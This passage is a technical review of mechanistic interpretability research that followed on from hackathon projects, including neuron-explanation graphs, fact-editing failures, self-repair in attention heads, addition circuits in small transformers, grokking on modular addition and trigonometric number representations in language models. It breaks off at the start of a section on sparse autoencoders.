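Nanda objected that later tokens can't affect an earlier activation in this kind of model. In the example, five of the nine variants score exactly 2.90. All five begin with `.](bjc201` and differ only after that. The four variants that switch the neuron off all change that beginning. The neuron's activation probably peaks within those first few tokens. If so, later tokens could not have changed the score, and the five variants provide no more information than one would.

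Five months later, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, presented a corrected and much extended method:

1. Find the token on which the neuron activates most strongly, and delete all the sentences after it.
2. Delete everything before that token too, then put the preceding tokens back one at a time until the neuron reaches at least half its original activation.
3. Replace each token in turn with a blank and calculate its importance, 1 − (activation with the blank / original activation). If the activation falls from 4 to 1, for example, the importance is 0.75.
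4. Ask BERT for substitutes for the important tokens, as in the weekend version.
5. Combine the results into a graph that shows which tokens activate the neuron and what has to come before them.

One such graph shows a neuron that activates on the word "except", but only after certain other words.

The graph was the most important addition because it predicts which tokens in new text will make the neuron fire, which here means reaching at least half its maximum activation. A wrong graph gets a low score when these predictions are checked, whereas a person reading examples can easily misunderstand a neuron and never find out.

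The next month, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one fairly modest GPU. They compared the graphs with two simple baselines. One predicts that a neuron will fire on any token that has previously activated it, and the other does so only when the same five tokens also precede it. In the table, precision is the share of predicted firings that happened, recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two.

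| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| First | Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| First | Token and context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Last | Graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Last | Single tokens | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Last | Token and context | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 in every layer, but in the last layer most of their predicted firings were wrong. Neurons there tend to respond to abstract ideas that many different words can express, which a graph of exact tokens can't represent well. The test was also fairly easy, because Foote and colleagues chose a type of model whose neurons tend to have a single meaning and tested the graphs only on the texts that activate each neuron most.

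The graphs also let researchers search a whole model. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs with the same token as both trigger and context, and found a neuron that seems to respond to almost any repeated sequence. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs.

The acknowledgements don't mention the hackathon. The evidence for the connection is that the two versions share an author and that both shorten the text and then use BERT to vary it.

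OpenAI researchers later used Neuron to Graph on sparse autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation claiming that it activates on every "stop" scores well on a test that mostly measures recall, even though the explanation is far too broad. Measuring precision would have exposed the mistake, but doing so with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so the researchers used "an improved version" of Neuron to Graph instead.

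They used it to compare TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, with the more common ReLU autoencoders. At a similar number of active features, the explanations of TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall and over 0.9 times the precision of those for ReLU features. They took this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, but warned that the method captures only very simple patterns.

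OpenAI's version, as described, keeps the pruning step that Foote and colleagues had corrected, which cuts the text down to the shortest ending that activates the feature. It also still tries blanks in each position. It has no BERT step, which was one of the things Nanda had liked most about the weekend project.

### Loud facts

ROME edits a fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher spent the weekend studying what else such an edit does. They found that some related facts didn't change when they should have. A model edited to say that Michelle Obama was married to Trump didn't infer that Trump was married to her, and a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome didn't place it in Italy.

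More seriously, edits changed answers they should have left alone. After the Louvre edit, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called this a "loud fact". The usual benchmark didn't detect it because the test prompts are about other subjects and don't mention the Louvre. The team proposed a stricter measure called Specificity+.

Six months later, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues tested the idea in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). According to the paper's acknowledgements, they ran the first versions of the experiments at Apart's hackathon.

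CounterFact+ builds on an existing benchmark, CounterFact, which has 21,919 false statements. For each one, a researcher edits the model to accept the statement and then asks about related subjects whose answers should stay the same. For example, one edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and a test prompt then asks for Montesquieu's native language. CounterFact+ puts the edited fact before the test prompt, so the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

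The score is the share of prompts for which the model gives the correct answer (French) a higher probability than the answer from the edit (English). MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the edit over several layers.

| Method | GPT-J, old prompts | GPT-J, new prompts | GPT-2 XL, old prompts | GPT-2 XL, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
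| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Even the unedited GPT-J scores 0.20 lower on the new prompts, possibly because language models tend to predict words that have just appeared in their input. With ROME, the score falls by 0.46, so about 0.26 of that fall is due to the edit. The same calculation gives 0.22 for MEMIT and only 0.05 for fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT do at least as well as fine-tuning on the old prompts but clearly worse on the new ones.

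ROME's lowest score on the new prompts was 0.11, in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.72 on the old ones. The edited model gave the edit's answer the higher probability on about 90% of the new prompts, though the unedited model did so on just over half.

This score compares only two words, so it can't detect a rise in the probability of a related word such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a second measure that covers every word w in the vocabulary:

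NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

P is the unedited model's probability for the next word and P* is the edited model's. The result is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. In GPT-J, the result was about 5 times as large on the new prompts as on the old ones for ROME and 11 times for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning copes less well when someone paraphrases the edited statement, so these results don't make it the best way to edit a fact. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also didn't test long conversations or several edits at once. But the main claim from the weekend held up on thousands of prompts and in three models. The weekend produced the discovery and the idea for a better test, and the full benchmark, the second measure and the results for MEMIT followed over the next months.

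### Backups of backup heads

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil, who found backups of the backup heads, started from a possible objection to the earlier work. Ablation puts a model in an unusual state, and the backup behaviour might be a side effect of the particular values used to replace a head's output. They got similar results with several kinds of replacement, which makes that explanation less likely.

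They don't seem to have published a follow-up paper, but others studied the same phenomenon on a larger scale. Eight months after the hackathon, *The Hydra Effect*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reported that when they ablated an attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected might be the cause, can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also found that late MLP layers suppress the most likely next token, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 Small.

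McDougall and colleagues then showed how to divide the credit for self-repair among components. If xᵢ is a later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and yᵢ its contribution afterwards, the share for component c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

If later components together contribute 2.0 more after the ablation and one head accounts for 0.5 of that increase, that head's share is 25%.

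Nanda had urged the weekend team to find out why backup heads react as they do. He later co-wrote *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, which gives a partial answer for ordinary text. One mechanism is the last LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates its logits. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, this step scales up everything that remains. In another mechanism, small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output stop doing so when the head is removed. The amount of repair varied a lot between prompts, and the model sometimes overcorrected.

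The LayerNorm result complicates the idea of a backup head, because a later head can seem to contribute more after an ablation even if its own output hasn't changed. This happens when LayerNorm scales that output up. The weekend team tried several kinds of ablation, which can't rule this out. Their result was a useful check on an early finding, but there is no sign that the later studies built on it.

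### A neuron that predicts "an"

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo took part in the January 2023 hackathon from London. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", a choice that depends on a word the model hasn't generated yet. According to their weekend report, *We Discovered An Neuron*, they adapted the method from the indirect object identification study. They patched the activation of each neuron in turn and looked for the ones that raised the logit of "an".

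Finding a suitable prompt was surprisingly hard. Miller and Neo gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which also predicts "an" less often than it should. The prompt that worked describes someone climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Miller and Neo found that a single MLP neuron was largely responsible for this prediction.

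Nanda thought the summary undersold the result. The neuron helps predict the word "an", which he considered much cooler than the original wording's suggestion that it responds to the word. He advised Miller and Neo to turn the project into a blog post with a public notebook, and they published the post less than three weeks after the hackathon.

The post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) adds evidence from the weights. The vector that this neuron writes to the residual stream matches the model's vector for "an", so when the neuron activates, it directly raises that token's logit. Miller and Neo then looked for the same match elsewhere and found other neurons that predict a specific token. They also examined the "an" neuron's activity on a large, varied set of texts, because a patching result from one prompt shows only that the neuron matters for that prompt.

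The weekend report already mentions "further evidence", so it is unclear which of these checks came later. The discovery itself was certainly made that weekend, and it concerns a real language model. But Miller and Neo say they still don't have a full answer to their original question. The neuron explains how the model produces "an" once it is going to name an apple, but not how it works out that the next word will begin with a vowel.

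### Adding numbers from left to right

Philip Quirke's entry for the July 2023 hackathon took up a question that is also on Nanda's problem list, which is why a small network learns the digits of five-digit sums in separate jumps. The order of the jumps also varies between training runs. Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, suggested that the model learns three simple tasks for each column of digits:

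- **Base add:** add the two digits and ignore any carry, so 5 + 6 gives 1.
- **Carry:** check whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- **Sum to 9:** check whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass through to the next column.

Of two further tasks, one applies a carry to the next column and the other passes it along a row of columns that each sum to 9. Quirke estimated that base add alone gets about 50% of digits right, that applying carries adds another 45%, and that passing them along adds the last 5%. Because the model can learn these tasks at different times, its accuracy would improve in jumps.

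He listed experiments that could test the idea but ran none of them, citing time pressure and his inexperience with the tools. The weekend project therefore produced no evidence from inside a model.

Three months later, Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, had the evidence. They studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. People add from right to left so that they know about each carry before they need it, but this model writes the answer from left to right and has to predict the carry before it has written the lower digits. For each digit in the middle of the answer, Quirke and Barez concluded that it does the following:

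1. One head does the base add for that column.
2. Another head looks one column to the right and checks whether the digits there make a carry, sum to 9, or do neither.
3. The remaining head looks two columns to the right and checks for a carry.
4. The MLP combines the results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and it has learned the right digit for each.

They tested the heads by ablation. On questions with no carries, ablating the base add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This is strong evidence for the first step, but they hadn't tested their account of the MLP experimentally.

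Their explanation predicts that the model will fail when a carry has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9. To get the hundreds digit of 45 + 55, the model uses the 0 + 0 in that column, the sum of 9 in the tens column and the carry from the units, and correctly writes 1. But to get the thousands digit of 445 + 555, it uses only the thousands, hundreds and tens. The hundreds and tens each sum to 9, and the carry starts in the units column, which the heads don't attend to for this digit. A model that followed the procedure exactly would answer 0000 instead of 1000.

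Quirke and Barez found that the model did have high loss on such sums. The problem didn't show in its average loss, which was only 0.009 after training on five-digit addition, because these sums are so rare. A second model, with a different random seed and a slightly different answer format, had the same weakness.

Quirke and Barez published the paper at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference, and thanked Kran in it for organising the hackathon. The three tasks in the paper are almost the same as those in the weekend report. The months in between went into training models, measuring the loss for each digit and running the ablations.

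The work continued for years. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; revised July 2026) reports on 46 models, most with two or three layers. The one-layer model from 2023 got 99% of sums right, but 29 of the new models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The 2023 model had also seen extra examples of long carries in training and still failed on them, so the additional layers probably made much of the difference.

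The new models solve the problem by tracking uncertain carries. Each column gets a value of 1 if its digits produce a carry by themselves, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9. To determine whether a carry will reach a given column, the model uses the value of the column to its right. If that value is U, it uses the next column to the right, and so on. For 445 + 555, the values are U, U and 1, so the carry passes through every column and the answer correctly begins with 1.

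Quirke and colleagues also ran much harder tests than in 2023. In one five-digit model, they kept the 48 components that their explanation needed and replaced the other 104 with average values. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, but none when the 48 components were chosen at random. With a harsher form of ablation, it kept 62%. In models that do both addition and subtraction, the same test initially gave poor results for subtraction, with as little as 19% of accuracy remaining in one case, though Quirke and colleagues say they found the cause and fixed it.

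They are cautious about extending their findings to larger models, and cite an analysis showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a widely used commercial language model from Anthropic, adds differently, by combining memorised results with rough estimates of size. Over three years, a hypothesis from a weekend hackathon developed into an unusually complete account of how purpose-built networks add.

### A project that stopped

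Another team at the July 2023 hackathon also worked on multi-digit addition. Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023), in *Experiments in Superposition*, took their ideas from the superposition section of Nanda's list and set out to cover as much ground as possible. They started four projects:

- They trained an attention-only transformer with 32 very small heads to add six-digit numbers, to see how heads share work when there are more things to attend to than heads.
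- They searched the weights of a two-layer model of children's stories for groups of related neurons.
- They tried to make a version of Neuroscope for the same family of models.
- They studied how dropout and other training choices affect toy models of superposition.

The addition model reached about 98% accuracy on new sums, and the team's plots suggest that different combinations of heads contribute to different answers. The search through the weights showed some structure, which disappeared when the team substituted random weights as a sensible control, but they hadn't yet looked at what the grouped neurons do. The new Neuroscope wasn't working by the deadline.

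The report also has a mistake that a supervisor might have caught. The team argues that heads must cooperate because there are 45 ways to add two digits and get 9 or less, which is more than the 32 heads. There are actually 55 ways if the order of the digits matters and 30 if it doesn't. Since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer, a network might well treat them as one case, which would leave fewer cases than heads. The heads may still cooperate, but the count doesn't prove that they must.

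None of the four projects appears to have led to a later paper. By Sunday, Thaman and colleagues had a trained model, several experiments and many plots, while Quirke had run no experiments. But Quirke had one question and a list of tests that could prove him wrong, so his next steps were clear. He also went on to work with Apart and an experienced co-author, which may have mattered just as much.

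## How much of this work repeated toy-model studies, and what did the toy models teach?

At the July 2023 hackathon, Quirke studied small networks that add numbers, and so did Thaman's team. Newcomers repeatedly chose a few such tasks. Addition and finding the largest or smallest number in a list appear in the problem lists, the hackathons, the papers and the puzzles.

| When | Largest or smallest number | Addition |
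|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Hackathon entry on the smallest number in a list | – |
| December 2022 | Problem on Nanda's list (two numbers) | Problems on Nanda's list: modular addition without attention, modular subtraction, five-digit addition |
| 2023 to early 2024 | Notebook in Bailey's spreadsheet | Entries by Quirke and by Thaman and colleagues, Quirke and Barez's paper, one of McDougall's challenges |
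| Later in 2024 to 2026 | Bau Lab puzzle | Quirke and colleagues' 46 models |

Sorting has a similar history. Algorithmic toy models were much more common in the finished work on Nanda's list than at the first hackathon.

### Adding on a circle

Much of this work follows the pattern of the modular addition study. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, with 0 coming after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain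 it.

They found that the network had learned this procedure:

1. Place each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), so as a increases, each value rises and falls like a wave.
2. Combine the two positions to get the position of the sum. For the cosine, this uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and there is a similar one for the sine.
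3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), and add up the scores from all the circles.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c is the right answer.

The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 7. Take a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With two circles, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
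|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With only the first circle, the right answer would lead by 0.38. The second circle increases the lead to 1.60.

Having several circles matters even more modulo 113, and this network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the k = 14 circle alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But the k = 35 circle scores the same wrong answer at −0.99.

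The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with that sum reduced the loss. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same frequencies earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the circular mechanism gradually formed, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards zero, then removed the remaining memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs jumped. So an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been developing for thousands of passes. However, the researchers could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

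### Which repeat studies tested something?

A repeat study is more useful if it could show that an earlier claim was wrong. The claims in the modular addition study were precise enough to check this way, and some needed correction.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism. Researchers nicknamed the original procedure the Clock and its rival the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network adds the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates:

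cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

This gives half the needed angle, which the MLP layer then has to convert into the full angle. Small networks without attention also use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers do, about half as many as there are numbers, which would be 56 for modulo 113. Problem 3.3 on Nanda's list concerns a network without attention, so a beginner who repeated the famous study on one could have learned something new. The 2025 paper proposes one abstract algorithm meant to cover all these mechanisms.

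A repeat study of multiplication overturned an earlier reading. Previous researchers had looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime and found every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition rather than multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The sum is 9, which is 3 on a six-hour clock, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the same as 4 × 5. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, it again uses only a few frequencies, and multiplication becomes addition on a clock.

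Some studies changed the operation or the type of network to see whether the account still held. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, such as combining permutations, to test whether different networks learn the same thing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images.

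Other papers used the known algorithm to test theories of grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) splits a network's output into the part that comes from the trigonometric algorithm and the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) returns to addition modulo 113, again training on 30% of pairs, and restricts the network's structure to see whether it then skips the memorisation phase.

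*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) is closer to adding another task. It extends the analysis to modular polynomials and assumes from the start that a transformer with attention uses trigonometric identities. Such a study can show where a familiar pattern occurs but is less likely to reveal that the usual account is wrong.

The results of most beginner projects on sorting or finding a maximum mattered less. Qi and Zhong explained their sorting network well, but they had no established claim about how networks sort to confirm or refute. Quirke and colleagues ran a better test by checking one account of addition across 46 models.

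### The criticism

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, MIT researcher Stephen Casper complains that much of the field's progress has come from "streetlight interpretability". He thinks interpretability researchers tend to choose models and tasks they already expect to be able to explain, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. If so, their successes are weak evidence that the same methods would work on a model someone urgently needed to understand.

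Casper had argued in an earlier post that toy tasks also give researchers an unrealistic advantage. Anyone who studies a network that adds already knows several ways to add, so they can guess the mechanism and check it. But people use neural networks mainly for problems they can't write a program for, where nobody has a list of likely mechanisms. He thought the modular addition study itself left little room for plausible doubt, but he complained that such studies don't prepare the field for harder cases.

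By 2025 Nanda had reached a similar practical conclusion about his own best-known toy model. In his guide that year, he listed algorithmic toy models among the field's past fads. He thought the work had shown that such models are "sometimes" interpretable, but he considered them too artificial for deeper findings to carry over to real models. In his 2022 problem list, he had already called the category "interpretability on easy mode" and said he was less excited about it than about some others, though he recommended it as a place to start and practise.

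### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Casper set two challenges to see how researchers would do on tasks they hadn't chosen. For each, he wrote a secret rule for labelling data, trained a small network on the labels, and published the network. Contestants had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the docstring circuit, and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both at an Alignment Jam hackathon and published their solutions that May.

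The network in the first challenge sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, plotted the activations of its 200 neurons in two dimensions and found that they formed a V. Images with label 0 were at the corner, and those with label 1 lay along the two arms. Images on one arm resembled a handwritten 1 that Casper had supplied as a hint, and images on the other resembled the negative of that 1, with light and dark swapped.

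They then sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. Their first ablation failed because the resting value of the negative detectors was below zero, so setting them to zero made the network assign label 1 to almost every image. When they instead set each ablated neuron to its minimum value, the results matched their account. Ablating the negative detectors reduced accuracy to chance on images that resembled the negative and hardly affected accuracy on other images.

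Their hardest test was causal scrubbing. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image, chosen so that nothing should change if their explanation was right. About 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Casper's rule was to give label 1 to images whose pixel-by-pixel distance from the handwritten 1 was either small or large, and label 0 to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expressed it differently, by multiplying each image x by the template c minus a uniform grey, and adding up the results. The two versions nearly coincide. If a template pixel c is exactly 0 or 1, then

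|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5)

so the distance falls as their sum rises. Casper confirmed the solution and called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. The challenge had one flaw, which is that his hint allowed another person to find the rule without looking inside the network at all.

The second challenge was a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's rule combined conditions such as x² < 200√y with a pattern that depends on the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8. The network was right on 98.6% of all pairs.

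Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that variation in attention between inputs hardly mattered. When they fixed each head's attention at its average, the network still got 92.7% of pairs right. With attention fixed, each number adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. The network's answer depends mostly on two directions in the residual stream, and it answers 1 only if the total along both exceeds a threshold. The MLP layer makes this comparison. A causal scrubbing test of this explanation preserved about 94% of the full network's labels.

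But they didn't recover Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could read it from the weights because the network had never learned it. The network had memorised the training examples in compressed form and used nearby examples to fill in the gaps. Casper agreed and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

Casper drew a pessimistic conclusion from the fact that this network only interpolated between examples. In the modular addition study, training had produced a compact procedure, which he calls program induction. If most networks interpolate, he argued, researchers shouldn't expect to find neat algorithms in them, and even an excellent explanation of a network may teach people little about the subject it was trained on. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see the missing rule as a loss, because they wanted to know what the model does and had worked out most of it. They also doubted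 that the rule would help predict the model's behaviour.

One network is weak evidence about neural networks in general. Casper's rule was also an arbitrary patchwork, so training had no elegant method to find, as it does with modular addition. The result does show that success with addition is a poor guide to what a researcher will find in a task they didn't choose. But we can't infer much about beginners from it, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called themselves somewhat experienced. They needed about 24 working hours for each challenge, plus several days of testing and writing, and several other people who contacted Casper had got stuck.

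### Reasons to study toy models anyway

People who defend toy models against the charge of hand-picking usually argue that the answer can be checked, because the researcher knows exactly what the network should output.

In Casper's second challenge, knowing the rule behind the labels did not settle how the network produced them. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later analysis of the same network, gives a fairly different account of that process.

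Researchers can also create known answers in larger models. Casper and his colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misclassify an image, in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured how well people could identify each trigger using an interpretability tool. With the best existing method, people chose the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that a competition to beat this result ended in March 2024 with four successful entries, one of which set a new record. But developing a new method for a classifier like this would be hard for someone in their first weekend of research.

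A commenter on Casper's post made a more practical case for toy problems, arguing that they are accessible, easy to repeat, and isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can try immature methods on them and discard those that don't scale. Casper replied that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and poor scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive. They disagreed partly about proportion, since Casper had written elsewhere that people should do exploratory work on toy models, but that it shouldn't be most of what the field does.

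Another defence is that these projects mainly produce more skilled researchers. It came up in a 2023 online exchange about projects in MATS, the mentoring programme where Heimersheim and Janiak studied the docstring circuit. One participant had the impression that people very often took their projects from Nanda's list and often meant them for "skilling up". The argument was that people in traditional sciences spend years practising on problems that no serious researcher would work on.

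The reply was that this assumes the problems on Nanda's list are easier than projects that test a prediction from some theory of neural networks, and that perhaps nobody had checked whether they are. This is a good objection, because if a beginner can learn equally well from a project that tests something, there is little reason to choose one that doesn't. The replications among Nanda's 2025 starter projects are a step toward projects that test something.

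Exercises don't need to be new, though. Thousands of physics students have timed a pendulum, and it's equally fine for hundreds of people to explain how a small network finds the largest number in a list. Repetition becomes a problem when people present an exercise as a discovery, or when so many experienced researchers do exercises that few are left for harder questions. Toy exercises can also give beginners the wrong expectations. Someone who has only worked on networks with a neat solution may keep looking for one in a network that interpolates.

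### Do large language models add the same way?

In 2022 Nanda guessed that none of the Fourier mathematics (sines and cosines) in his work on modular addition would carry over to other problems. He seems to have been too pessimistic.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three pretrained language models with roughly 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

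In the activations for a number a, they found one direction that grows steadily with a, and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they called the whole structure a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The periods make sense for numbers written in base 10. The circle of period 10 represents the last digit, and the circle of period 2 represents whether the number is even or odd.

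Several circles help here for the same reason as in the toy network. Suppose the model scored answers to 37 + 48 as the toy network does. The correct answer, 85, would score 1 on every circle. On the circle of period 100, the wrong answers 84 and 86 would each score 0.998, almost the same as 85. On the circles of period 10, 5 and 2, they would each score 0.81, 0.31 and −1. Over all four circles, 85 would total 4, while 84 and 86 would each total only 1.12.

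Finding a helix in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with activation patching. They patched in the helix's approximation of a number's activation and compared the effect with patching in the real one. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix, 6.13 for a general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition. But it did worse than the general-purpose compression on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

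They then traced the steps in GPT-J:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 turn these into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 read the answer from that helix and write it to the logits.

This is the Clock in outline, with important gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, so they only suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. Modelling the inputs to the most important neurons with waves and a linear term recovered about 75% of the performance these neurons give with their real inputs. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. Models that read each digit as a separate token must need an additional procedure.

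Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku led to a description of addition that sounds quite different. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLP layers, use it to draw an attribution graph for a prompt, and test the mechanism the graph suggests by changing features and observing the effect. According to a review of the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude adds with learned heuristics and features that work like a lookup table. One such feature activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Claude combines memorised results like this with the rough estimate of size that Quirke and colleagues mention.

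The two descriptions may be compatible. A feature for "ends in 6" repeats every ten numbers, so a model could build it from the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The rough estimate of size could come from the line and the slowest circle. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises earlier work that found a similar division in a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, with slow waves for the approximate size and fast waves for remainders. But that work attributed the remainders to the attention layers, while in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the addition. A lookup table also combines two digits differently than a rotation does, even if both start from the same representation. And Anthropic says its method shows only part of what happens inside the model, so the features it found may not be the whole mechanism.

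Later studies support the finding about representation more than the one about the algorithm. *Close enough?* cites evidence that different families of language models share wave-like representations of numbers, and that a model's accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows these waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also finds waves in every model it examines, but only certain combinations of training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer produce waves that a linear classifier can use to separate numbers. Finding waves in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can use them for arithmetic. In models trained from scratch on addition, whether waves appeared at all depended on the tokenizer.

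*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months and days of the week, for which a modular clock would seem ideal. The toy model, which uses such a clock, therefore suggests the wrong algorithm for the kind of problem it most resembles. The toy version of indirect object identification was also misleading about how many heads GPT-2 Small uses.

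The modular addition study still gave later researchers a specific hypothesis to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark say it inspired their account and also cite the work on the Pizza algorithm. They don't cite Quirke and Barez, although that paper is about ordinary addition. This may be because Quirke and Barez's network reads one digit at a time, while the three language models read each number from 0 to 99 as a single token.

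## How quickly does a problem list go out of date?

On 19 July 2024, about nineteen months after publishing his list of 200 problems, Nanda added a notice to its introduction. He wrote that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. One missing topic he mentioned was sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which he then considered one of the more interesting areas in the field.

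The list went out of date because researchers changed their minds about which questions mattered, not because they ran out of problems to solve. The records kept by Bailey and Kunvar show finished work for only about one problem in fifteen. Someone who reached the problems through Bailey's spreadsheet could easily miss this shift, and newcomers were still adding their names to it ten months after the notice.

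### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list. In a common version:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x′ = Df + c, loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

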